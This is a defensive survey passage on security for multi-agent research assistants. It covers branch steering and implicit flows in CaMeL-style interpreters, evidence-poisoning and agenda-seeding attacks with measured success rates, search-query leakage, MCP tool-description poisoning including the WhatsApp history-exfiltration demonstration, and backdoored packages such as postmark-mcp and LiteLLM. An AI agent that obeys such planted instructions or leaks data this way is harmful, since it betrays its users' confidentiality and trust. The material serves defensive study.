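Multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent branch steering, in which untrusted data determines which of the plan's existing steps run. If the program looks up penalties after a recall, Corrin can trigger that lookup by inventing a recall, which does little harm. But if the program also cancels an order after a recall, the fake recall could leave the firm without its valves. A program with *n* yes-or-no decisions can have up to 2^*n* paths, and the developer has to be willing to accept every path an attacker could select.

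The guarantee also doesn't prevent false data inside an approved plan. A page can lead the quarantined model to leave out every complaint about Corrin, and the Sender will then email the misleading report to the right person. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that only changed text as successful injections, so their count of zero doesn't cover this case.

A third gap is in CaMeL's interpreter. Garby and colleagues found that private data can affect a variable without changing its tags. Here is a version of their example, where `price` is Berrick's price and Corrin owns `offer_page`:

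```python
cheap = True
expensive = True
if price > 40:
    cheap = False
if cheap:
    expensive = False
if expensive:
    fetch(offer_page)
```

At 41 euros, the program sets `cheap` to false and the interpreter tags `cheap` as private. The program then skips the line that would change `expensive`, so `expensive` stays true and keeps its public tag. The interpreter allows the fetch, and Corrin learns that the price is above 40 euros. Researchers call this an implicit flow, because the steps the program runs or skips reveal information about the price without copying it.

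A web page can't plant this program, since the planning model writes it before reading any page. The pattern could still arise by accident or from text that the user pasted into the request. In multi-CaMeL, the same flaw could let a message depend on a tool's output without the interpreter detecting the dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation inherits this flaw.

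CaMeL also runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure. If a secret determines which attempts a policy blocks, each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret. Seven attempts would be enough to find a whole number between 1 and 100. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry failed runs, so it avoids this leak.

FIDES deliberately leaves out implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them all would practically forbid an agent from making any public call after reading private data. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer then can't tell an intended exception from a real leak.

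Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every value has a label and every exception to the integrity rules appears explicitly in the program. It stops a run if a private condition would change a public conversation. They give a computer-checked proof that untrusted input can't affect a trusted result except by preventing the program from finishing. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs, and it completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did when run without policies. This is promising, but banking tasks are much more predictable than research.

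### Can research follow a plan written in advance?

The main objection to these designs is that research has to change course in response to what the agents read. Costa and colleagues' definitions make this objection precise. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would solve a task when the available data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data *D*:

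⋂_{*d* ∈ *D*} *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

The valve comparison doesn't meet this condition because what the agents should look for depends on what they read in the forum. If users there complain about seals rather than rust, the agents should look for tests of seals. Luo and colleagues treat this dependence on earlier reading as a defining feature of research planning, but it is much less common in the benchmarks. Only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks.

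The objection is partly right, but a fixed program can allow some follow-up questions:

```python
query = "Berrick valves deliveries recalls finances"
notes = []
for i in range(3):
    pages = search_and_fetch(query)
    notes.append(quarantined("Summarise the main points", pages))
    query = quarantined("Write a search query for the most serious open question", notes)
```

The program fixes the number and type of tool calls, but the quarantined model writes the second and third queries, so the agents could still investigate Berrick's seals. They couldn't continue past three rounds, or switch to a tool that isn't in the program if the best evidence turned out to be in a database.

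Forum posts would still influence the searches, as they do in the original application, but the program limits what they can affect. The queries depend only on public pages, so they can't contain a contract price, and no query can become an email.

### A two-phase version of the valve application

A developer who wants more flexibility can let the agents research freely first and restrict them before they access private data or send anything. Meta suggests a similar order for satisfying its Rule of Two. Adding multi-CaMeL's separate channels would also keep web text out of the later instructions. There seems to be no published test of a two-phase research application, so the evidence for the design comes from tests of its parts.

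In the first phase, the Planner, Searcher and Reader work as ordinary agents. They can change topics and run as many searches as their budget allows. They have no access to the contracts, the analyst's mailbox or any stored memory. At the end, they save their findings with the label "untrusted", and the software permanently closes their web access.

In the second phase, a new planning model that has never seen the findings writes a program from the analyst's request:

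```python
terms = archivist(
    message="Extract price, delivery terms, penalties and end date "
            "for Aldane, Berrick and Corrin",
    variables={}
)
report = writer(
    message="Write a four-page comparison with citations",
    variables={"findings": findings, "terms": terms}
)
sender(
    message="Email the report provided to the analyst",
    variables={"report": report}
)
```

The interpreter runs this program under multi-CaMeL's rules, with a policy that only the analyst may receive the report. A quarantined model extracts the contract terms because the suppliers wrote parts of the contracts.

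Even if the forum thread with the fake "verification desk" completely takes over the Planner in the first phase, the Planner has no prices to reveal and can't call the Sender. The demand to contact the desk may remain in the findings, but the second phase treats those findings only as data. The ten offer pages can't reveal Berrick's price either, because the Reader can no longer open them.

But if a contract reveals that Berrick relies on a single foundry, the agents can't look the foundry up. The analyst could start another first phase with a question she types herself, but that would send the foundry's name outside the firm in a search query. She is better able than the software to judge whether that matters.

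A hijacked first phase can still waste its whole budget, and the search provider can see from its queries which suppliers the firm is comparing. The Writer's quarantined model sees the findings and the prices together, so planted text could also lead it to put a price into the address of a link or a remote image. The price would leave the firm when the analyst clicked the link or her email program loaded the image. Ordinary software should therefore remove remote images from the report and allow only links that exactly match addresses recorded in the first phase.

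The "untrusted" label also has to stay with the report after the run, or another agent may treat the forum's claims as the firm's own findings.

The analyst will also read whatever the first phase collected. If Corrin paid for the two forum posts about leaking seals, the report can repeat the complaint with an accurate citation, and no policy on tool calls will stop the analyst from choosing another supplier because of it.

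## Planted evidence and revealing search queries

Planted evidence is false or slanted content that someone publishes so that an agent will find it and rely on it. It contains no instructions. If Corrin paid for the two forum posts about Berrick's seals, the report is wrong even though every agent did what the analyst asked and stayed within its permissions.

Ordinary searching can also disclose secrets. A revealing query is a search whose wording reveals private information to the search provider or anyone else who can see the query. The Searcher is allowed to contact the provider, so it can disclose information this way without being tricked.

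Injection filters miss both problems because there is no injected command to detect. Separating instructions from data doesn't help either, since the forum posts are data and the analyst wants conclusions drawn from them. A paid complaint and an honest one could match word for word and differ only in who wrote them, why, and whether they are true.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

An attacker can plant evidence by adding it to a page the agents already read. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this method, which they call WARP, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and cancelling an internet subscription, through three open-source research systems. Pages on sites with user-supplied content, such as Reddit and YouTube, made up 17% to 23% of the URLs retrieved. The same few pages kept appearing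 for differently worded questions.

The researchers intercepted the search results and added about 13 words to the extract from one such page, so they never altered the live web. In one example, the added words praised Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant in Austin. The system's report then listed it among real restaurants as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread.

| System | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it in the report | Named the invented product or business |
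|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% |

In the paper's detailed results, reports named the invented product or business in 38% to 51% of cases where the system had retrieved the altered page. The abstract wrongly describes this range as the share of reports that cited the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat that description.

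All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums. On two topics about dietary supplements, the systems almost never retrieved the altered page. Industrial valves may also have few popular threads, although a single specialist forum could then dominate the results. The attack also worked with full Reddit threads instead of short extracts. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full threads, the reports named the invented entity in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved a thread.

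Zhang and colleagues didn't run full attacks on commercial products, because that would have meant posting false content on the live web. They measured only how often the products cited user-supplied pages, which made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's product. The study therefore gives no attack success rate for either. After an early version of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit communities about supplements said that people were already attempting such attacks.

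Filtering out unusual text didn't work because the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts, so a filter for odd wording would have removed genuine posts first. Blocking sites that host user posts stopped the attack, but it reduced Co-STORM's sources from an average of 12.5 to 10.2 per question. An automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the researchers doubt that this score reflects the loss of first-hand experience. In the valve comparison, blocking forums would remove Corrin's paid posts but also any early warning from mechanics who had seen real leaks.

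### One unreliable site, or several that agree

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo et al., 2025) added one unreliable website to real search results and tested 17 models in three agent designs. Its 300 cases were split evenly among misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful output and prompt injection, so some contained instructions to the model. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a design that searches once with the user's exact words and then answers.

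The researchers kept only cases in which the attack could succeed against a baseline agent, so that figure doesn't estimate how often a bad site misleads agents in normal use. Comparisons within the test are more useful. Hard-to-verify misinformation did the most damage, and prompts reminding the agent to be careful gave little protection. Reasoning models and designs that searched more effectively were generally harder to mislead.

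An attacker can counter an agent's cross-checking by publishing several pages that agree. In March 2026, a televised investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews and rankings of it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of fabricated agreement in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, using a benchmark called HAE-GEO. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages constant but varied how well supported the claim looked. At the lowest level, a page only asserted the claim. The next level placed it in a natural-looking guide or review, and the highest added apparent certifications, test reports and user feedback. Ten agents answered 120 questions using a collection of 72,039 ordinary pages and 770 planted ones.

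The agents became worse at recognizing the false evidence when more sources appeared to support it. Agents that chose their own searches endorsed fewer invented brands than models that received all the results at once, but they weren't consistently better at identifying bad evidence. A cautionary prompt led to more checking, but further checking rarely led an agent to correct a false claim it had already accepted.

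Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent. Suppose a forum user is three times as likely to report a leak if Berrick's seals are faulty as if they aren't. Five independent reports then multiply the odds of a fault by 3⁵, or 243, while five pages copied from one report multiply them only by 3. If Corrin would publish the complaint whether or not the seals leak, its pages shouldn't change the odds. An agent that counts pages without checking where their claims came from can't distinguish these cases.

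### Steering what the agents investigate

Planted evidence can also change the questions that agents ask. In *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes five documents that appear to build on one another. Each leads from an uncontroversial premise to a false claim, which later documents present as established. For a question about commercial nuclear fusion, the documents claimed that mainstream methods had failed and that "sonofusion" was taking over. The agent then added a sub-question about sonofusion, and searching for it brought up more of the planted documents.

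The researchers extracted 30 claims from each report and counted those that matched the planted documents. They gave more weight to claims that shape how a reader understands the subject than to simple facts. With five planted documents, the weighted share of matching claims averaged 26.4% across 25 questions. This measures how much of a report the attack affected, not how often it succeeded.

A further experiment separated the effect of the research plan from the effect of the evidence:

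| Research plan taken from | One planted document available | Five available |
|---|---|---|
| A run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| A run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more planted documents made no difference under the first plan, because the agent's searches rarely led to them. Under the second plan, the share rose even when only one planted document was available.

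Pan and colleagues responded with root query anchoring, which repeats the user's original question in the prompt whenever the agent proposes new sub-questions. On a subset of 10 questions, it reduced the affected share from 38.5% to 18.3%, and the reports scored higher for quality. Ten questions are too few to establish how well this works in general. The evidence can still include planted documents, and an attacker could write them to match the original question more closely.

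Luo and colleagues found that only 9 of 34 studies of research-agent security involved the planning stage. None examined how an attacker might promote a product by influencing the agent's plan, so the researchers ran their own experiment.

### Agenda seeding

In agenda seeding, the attacker invents a criterion that their product does well on and gets agents to use it when comparing products. Luo and colleagues tested this on an offline collection of pages covering 20 kinds of consumer product, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums. For each kind, they invented five models and scored them on four ordinary criteria. One model led on three of the four, so the right recommendation was clear. The attacker wanted agents to recommend the third-best model.

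The attacker had three pages on three websites. One was a buying guide that agreed with the mainstream reviews and never mentioned the attacker's product. It introduced a made-up measure, such as the "Transient Load Stability Index", and claimed most reviewers overlooked it. The other two pages were a laboratory report and a technical explainer, which said the attacker's product led on this measure by a wide margin. An agent that read the guide might search for the measure and find the laboratory report.

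For comparison, the researchers tried three pages of ordinary promotion, then the same pages with an added instruction telling AI assistants to rank the product first. The agent made three rounds of searches and wrote a short report with one top choice. The experiment comprised 3,520 runs in total, including tests of defences and variations on the attack. These are the main results without a defence, with 100 runs for each attack and collection:

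| Attack | Attacker's product first, 18 ordinary pages per category | Right product first | Attacker's product first, 6 ordinary pages | Right product first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

Ordinary promotion mostly failed because the other pages contradicted it. None of those pages mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted the attacker's claims about it. Under agenda seeding, at least 96% of the reports included the measure.

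The agents searched for it by name in 72% of runs on the larger collection and 88% on the smaller one. These searches weren't always necessary. On the smaller collection, the first round of general searches had already found the laboratory report or the explainer in 82% of runs.

Models also differed in how they used what they found. On the smaller collection, Qwen3.8-Flash chose the attacker's product in 47.5% of runs and Kimi-K3 in 30%, compared with 7.5% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek mentioned the invented measure in every report but rarely based its ranking on it.

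Luo and colleagues then tested four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek, using 160 runs for each figure:

| Defence | Attacker's product first | Right product first during the attack | Right product first with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
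| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

Injection detection didn't flag any of the agenda-seeding pages, and it increased token use by about 69%. Query anchoring in this experiment discarded follow-up searches whose meaning was too far from the original question. It removed only 39% of the searches for the invented measure, because a search about a product's performance looks relevant to someone choosing that product. Pan and colleagues' version changes the prompt instead of filtering searches, so this result doesn't show that their method would fail.

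The verification prompt told the agent to rely only on claims that several independent sources supported. It helped most, partly because the agent often declined to recommend anything, including in 12.5% of runs with no attack.

Provenance tagging records how the agent found each page. If the agent searches for a term that only one site has mentioned, the software marks the search results as depending on that site. The agent has instructions not to let those pages determine its conclusion. An attacker could get around this by mentioning the term on a second site. Tagging reduced the success rate of that version of the attack only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

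The collection was small and artificial, its search engine was much simpler than a commercial one, and the models ran without their reasoning modes. Luo and colleagues present the experiment as evidence that the attack can work, not as an estimate of how often it would succeed against real products.

In the valve comparison, Corrin could invent a "cold-start seal rating" and publish a guide that otherwise praises Aldane and Berrick. To limit the effect, the developer could have the analyst approve the comparison criteria at the start. If the agents found another criterion, the report would list it separately, name whoever proposed it, and leave it out of the ranking until she accepted it. She would still learn about any real problem with seals. This arrangement is untested and depends on her knowing enough about valves to judge a new criterion.

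### Citation laundering

Citation laundering makes a planted claim more credible by citing it among many sound citations in a careful-looking report. A citation check establishes whether the source supports the sentence, but not whether the source is right. If the Writer turned two forum complaints into "many customers", the check should catch the exaggeration. But "two forum users report leaking seals" would pass, because both users did post that and the page wouldn't show that Corrin had paid them.

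An analyst who opens a citation may not see the page that the agent saw. Luo and colleagues point out that a website can recognize an agent's software and show false text only to the agent, so the analyst would find a harmless page. They suggest fetching cited pages again through an independent connection and comparing the copies, though they have not tested this.

A laundered claim can also seem to have two sources when it has only one, if another agent cites both the stored report and the original forum thread. An "untrusted" label on the report wouldn't show that both citations trace back to the same thread, so the software also needs to keep the original source attached to each claim.

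Source weighting, which gives more influence to publishers with a good reputation, would reduce the effect of new websites that Corrin sets up. It would be less effective against a comment on a respected trade magazine's site if the whole site shared one reputation score. A developer could give comments a lower weight than articles, though this wouldn't help with a wiki, where strangers can edit the main text.

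Cross-checking works best with evidence that the suspected attacker couldn't have written. The firm already uses Berrick's valves, so its own maintenance records would be more useful for checking the seals than a third forum thread. The analyst or a separately authorized agent could consult those records after the web research ends. If no independent evidence exists, the report should say that the complaint came from two anonymous users and is unconfirmed.

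### What an observer learns from searches

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measures how much private information an observer could infer from an agent's web searches. Most of its 1,001 tasks combine questions about company documents with questions about public web pages, and the answer to one question often forms part of the next.

In one example, a private document shows that traffic at a retailer called Lee's Market grew by 15% in 2020. The agent searches the web twice for information about this growth, then asks about something else that was also 15%. No single search reveals that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer can infer it from the sequence. This is the mosaic effect, in which separate pieces of information reveal more together than individually.

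A second model acted as the observer and saw only the web searches, in order. The researchers distinguished three levels of leakage:

- **Intent:** the observer can identify the questions that the agent is researching.
- **Answers:** the observer can answer a specific question about the private documents.
- **Claims:** the observer can state a private fact without first receiving a question about it.

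Their main leakage rate counts tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or claim fully or partly right. It doesn't count intent alone. They compared three versions of the same small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| For task success | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| For task success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

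The version trained only for success leaked more, partly because it averaged 7.4 web searches per task, up from 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to combine. Its training rewarded useful searches but did not penalize what they disclosed. Telling the original model to protect privacy reduced leakage only to 25.5%, and did so mainly by making it search less.

The privacy training added a penalty for searches that revealed information. A separate classifier estimated *P*, the probability that a set of searches would leak something private. For each new batch of searches *w*, the training calculated two costs:

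direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

Here *W* contains the new batch and the relevant earlier searches. The penalty was the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose a new batch has a leak probability of 0.3 on its own, so its direct cost is zero. If the earlier searches had a leak probability of 0.4 and adding the new batch raises it to 0.9, the mosaic cost is 0.4. The training therefore discourages a search that makes a leak likely when combined with earlier ones, even if that search would be harmless alone.

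The privacy-trained model still made more searches than the original, at 5.1 per task, but the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share containing a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

Leakage also depends on the observer's ability. When Claude Opus 4.7 served as observer and judge on 100 tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of them for the privacy-trained model, about twice the original observer's rate on the same tasks. The ranking of the three versions stayed the same.

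The researchers designed the tasks to encourage leaks and let the observer see every search, so the leakage rates are likely higher than in ordinary use. They trained only models with up to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial research agents. A developer who can't retrain a model can still remove names and other identifying details before a search leaves the application. Removing every named entity from the privacy-trained model's searches reduced leakage to 1.1%, but the model then solved only 52.6% of the tasks.

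### A revealing query and a safer one

Suppose the Planner has already read Berrick's contract and wants to know whether the price is reasonable. It could ask the Searcher to use either of these queries:

| Query | What the search provider could learn |
|---|---|
| "Berrick valve 41 euros alternatives Aldane Corrin switch 2027" | The price, the competing suppliers and a possible plan to leave Berrick |
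| "Industrial valve price comparison 2026" | Somebody is interested in valve prices |

The safer query gives less specific results, but the Writer can compare them with the contract inside the application. Some searches need a supplier's name. "Berrick delivery delays" reveals little alone, but together with searches for prices at Aldane and Corrin, it suggests that one of Berrick's customers is considering changing suppliers.

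The two-phase design keeps contract details out of these searches unless the analyst includes them in her request, but it doesn't hide which suppliers she is comparing. The Searcher could make this harder to work out by sending the same queries about every large valve maker, though this would cost more and return many irrelevant pages.

Rewording searches also doesn't limit what someone can learn from the Reader's website visits. Luo and colleagues cite work by Jeong and colleagues, who inferred hidden prompts from the sequence of sites that research agents visited and from the size and timing of network traffic, without seeing any search text.

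## Third-party tools, connectors and packages

The Searcher reaches its search provider through a connector, software that offers the provider's service to agents as a tool. If another company wrote the connector, that company can read every query and alter every result, which puts the company at level C6 on Luo and colleagues' scale of attackers. Most of the evidence about attacks from this position comes from security companies' demonstrations, public advisories and statements by the software's maintainers.

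### Why a tool's description is an input to the model

A model chooses its tools by reading the descriptions that MCP servers send, so instructions planted in a description can direct it just as instructions planted in a web page can. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), using a tool description with instructions to forward the whole conversation to the attacker as soon as the user typed an ordinary phrase such as "thank you".

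Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) explains that the model receives a tool's full description, while many applications show the user a simplified version or none.

Tool descriptions also create a problem for designs such as CaMeL, which keep web pages away from the planning model. The planning model must read these descriptions before it writes a program, so a poisoned description could add a tool call to the plan. A description from another company's server is untrusted content, so CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the developer has checked or rewritten the description.

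### Four ways a tool can do harm

| Problem | How it works | In the valve application |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description | The description contains instructions for the model | A search tool's description tells the Searcher to name the firm in every query |
| Description changed after approval, or "rug pull" | The server replaces a harmless description with a poisoned one | The same instruction appears a month after the developer's review |
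| Interference with another tool, or "shadowing" | One tool's description changes how the model uses a different tool | An agent with both search and email tools sends its emails to a stranger |
| Malicious code | The tool's program does harm, whatever the model reads | An email package copies every report to a stranger |

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a poisoned description, a change after approval and interference in one demonstration. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate MCP server for reading and sending the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's MCP server that offered a random fact of the day. The attacker's description was harmless when the user approved it.

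The second time the attacker's server started, it sent a new description, in which the attacker claimed that WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number and include earlier messages as proof of identity. When the user then asked the agent to send a message, the agent sent the chat history to the attacker.

The agent did not need to call the fact tool. It used the legitimate WhatsApp tool with the user's own access, so sandboxing the attacker's server would not have stopped the attack. The application asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed a bare phone number and a short greeting. The stolen history was off to the right, visible only by scrolling.

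Invariant Labs also tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the victim a WhatsApp message with planted text. This also worked, but was slightly harder and needed different wording. The researchers suggest that training may lead models to treat tool results as less authoritative than tool descriptions.

They don't report a success rate for either attack, and they sell a product that protects against such attacks. In 2025, the MCPTox benchmark tested models on 1,312 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, according to aicentral, in *The Model Context Problem*. Newer models generally resist injection better, so these rates shouldn't be applied to them.

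### postmark-mcp: a copy of every email

Postmark sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, somebody published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. The package let agents send email through Postmark. Postmark says it had no part in the package, and that the impersonator released 15 versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public advisory, confirms that this version sent a blind copy of users' emails to an outsider.

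The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, describes 1,500 downloads a week and guesses that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that a fifth of one week's downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. Paubox, another vendor, gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi also describes months of clean use, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If ThaiCERT's dates are right, the 15 clean versions appeared within two days, so a long version history is poor evidence that a package has been in use for long.

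The backdoor was one added line of code. A validator that checks the Sender's tool call would have approved the call, because it listed only the analyst as a recipient and the package added the extra recipient afterwards. A limit on network destinations wouldn't have stopped the copy either, since it left through Postmark like any other email. The mail service itself would have had to restrict recipients to stop it.

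### mcp-remote: an honest tool with a flaw

mcp-remote connects applications that can use only local MCP servers to servers elsewhere. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, that let a malicious server run commands on the connecting computer. When a server requires a login, it tells mcp-remote which web address to open in the user's browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed this address on without adequate checks, so an attacker could send a specially written address that the computer would treat as a command.

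The attacker could run any command on Windows, and could start programs on macOS and Linux but with less control over them. The attack could happen during the connection, before any model had read a tool description. JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.6 out of 10, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation when it was published on 9 July 2025.

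### LiteLLM: a backdoor in the real package

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives an application a single interface to many model providers. Many agent frameworks install it automatically. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The malicious versions searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent these to a server that didn't belong to LiteLLM. Unlike postmark-mcp, LiteLLM was the genuine project. The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when preparing its releases.

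Published figures for the incident differ. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* gives three hours and nearly 47,000 downloads. PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The smaller download count probably covers only 46 minutes, a period for which *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes*, from Shi's AI Notebook, reports 46,996 downloads. LiteLLM says the compromised versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are the most credible because it runs the registry and published a timeline of the reports it received. Automated systems may install a package many times a day, so download counts don't show how many companies were infected.

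Help Net Security also attributes the attack to an autonomous bot. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM mentions one in its account.

### What the large counts can show

Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Agent skills are sets of written instructions that an agent loads into its context. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and code that runs during installation or loading in 16%. Among the flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

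The 22% is a share of flagged servers, and the magazine doesn't say how many Ox flagged, so a developer can't use the figure to estimate how likely a given server is to be poisoned. The comparison does suggest that a scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss many of the suspicious components. Ox sells security products, so it benefits when the threat looks large. Anthropic has disputed an earlier Ox finding, an alleged flaw in MCP itself, arguing that the user has to approve the change that makes the attack possible (ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain attacks* reports both positions).

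Flagged components can far outnumber confirmed attacks. Snyk (2026), also a vendor, found that 1,467 agent skills, or 36.82% of its sample, had at least one security flaw. *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 highly malicious skills, confirmed by hand, from a scan of a public skill marketplace.

The non-profit security project OWASP counted published advisories instead, in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. Of the 53 agent projects it tracked, these had the most, as Help Net Security reports:

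| Project | Security advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

The table is evidence that agent software needs regular security updates, but it doesn't rank the projects by safety. Popular projects attract more people looking for flaws, and careful maintainers publish more of the flaws they find. A project with no advisories may have had no one looking. Seven of the projects release a new version at least once a day, and one averaged a release every eight hours, which is too fast for most developers to review each one.

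### Fixed versions and hashes

A developer can pin each package to an exact version. A lock file records these versions, including those of packages that other packages install, along with a hash of each file. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file does. Without this record, an update can arrive unnoticed. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) notes that MCP servers set to use the latest version fetch new packages whenever an agent loads them.

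The backdoor didn't affect LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software with pinned packages. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, so they took the newest version automatically.

A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer recorded. The malicious LiteLLM files were regular uploads to PyPI, so anyone who created a lock file during the attack would have recorded the malware's hash. Pinning can also keep a known flaw in place. A developer who pinned mcp-remote at 0.1.15 and never updated it would still have a vulnerable copy. The software that enforces the pin can fail too. In *Plugin4Shell*, the security company AIR claims this happened with plugins for four coding agents.

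PyPI recommends waiting a set period, for example three days, before installing any new release. A three-day wait would have avoided the LiteLLM backdoor, which PyPI blocked within hours. Three days wouldn't have been enough for postmark-mcp, because the public advisory appeared nine days after the malicious version. Waiting also delays fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for known flaws and let security updates skip the wait.

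### Approving a changed description again

Invariant Labs recommends hashing tool descriptions too. The application would store a hash of everything the model receives about a tool, including the names and descriptions of its arguments. If the server later sent anything different, the application would block the tool until somebody reviewed the change. This would have stopped the altered fact-of-the-day tool.

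Checking a tool's description for changes does not help if the description was malicious from the start. Ox reports that in 82% of cases the first version it observed was already malicious, which leaves no clean version for comparison. The check would not have detected the postmark-mcp backdoor, because the backdoor was in the code. Frequent harmless edits could also lead reviewers to approve changes without reading them.

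A stricter method is for the developer to write the tool descriptions, so that the publisher's descriptions never reach the model, even if they change on the server. The developer then has to keep the descriptions accurate as the tool changes, and the tool's results can still contain planted instructions.

### Separate credentials for each server

Each server should have its own credential, limited to its task, so that a malicious search connector can't use the access meant for email. But separate credentials protect little if one program can read all of them. Invariant Labs got the coding agent Cursor to read a settings file that typically holds the credentials for all of a user's MCP servers, then pass the contents to a malicious tool for adding numbers. The LiteLLM malware searched the whole machine for credentials. Each connector should therefore run in its own sandbox that contains only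 its own credential.

Even with this, one tool can still interfere with another. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the agent used the WhatsApp credential on the attacker's behalf, so the attacker never had to hold it. The developer also has to keep an untrusted tool's description away from any agent that can send messages.

### Servers whose code nobody outside can inspect

When a publisher runs an MCP server on its own machines, a customer can't pin the version or check the code that is running. The publisher could release clean source code and run different code. Ox puts the share of such servers at 67%, though it's unclear whether this refers to all MCP servers or only the flagged ones.

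A developer can look for changes in a server's behavior by sending test queries and comparing the answers over time. These tests can miss changes because a server can treat one customer differently from the rest, and Invariant Labs notes that an attacker could activate a poisoned description only briefly or only for chosen users. A contract can require the publisher to announce changes, but it doesn't help the developer detect a change that the publisher conceals. It is more dependable to send the server as little private data as possible and treat everything it returns as untrusted.

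### Adding a search connector to the valve application

Suppose the developer wants the Searcher to use a search engine for the engineering trade press. The search engine's company offers a connector either as a package that the developer can run or as a server that the company hosts. The developer chooses the package because they can inspect its code.

The developer starts from a link in the search company's own documentation, because Postmark's case showed that a familiar name on npm doesn't prove a package is genuine. The developer then reads the code and pins a version at least two weeks old, along with every package it installs. The connector runs in a sandbox that contains only a search credential and can reach only the search company's servers.

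The developer then writes a one-sentence description of the tool and gives the tool only to the Searcher. Since the Searcher has no email tool, even a poisoned description couldn't redirect the report as directly as in the WhatsApp attack. The malicious instruction would have to end up in the search results and get past the Planner, and the limit on the Sender's recipients would still apply.

| Later event | What the developer's setup does | Remaining risk |
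|---|---|---|
| The company releases a new version | Keeps the old one until a review and the waiting period are over | The reviewer misses one malicious line |
| The connector's description changes | Blocks the tool and asks the developer to review it | The description stays the same while the code behaves differently |
| Somebody publishes a flaw in the pinned version | Alerts the developer, who reviews and installs the repair without waiting | An attacker uses the flaw before the repair |
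| The search engine starts to rank Corrin's pages first | Nothing, because neither the package nor the description has changed | The report favours Corrin |

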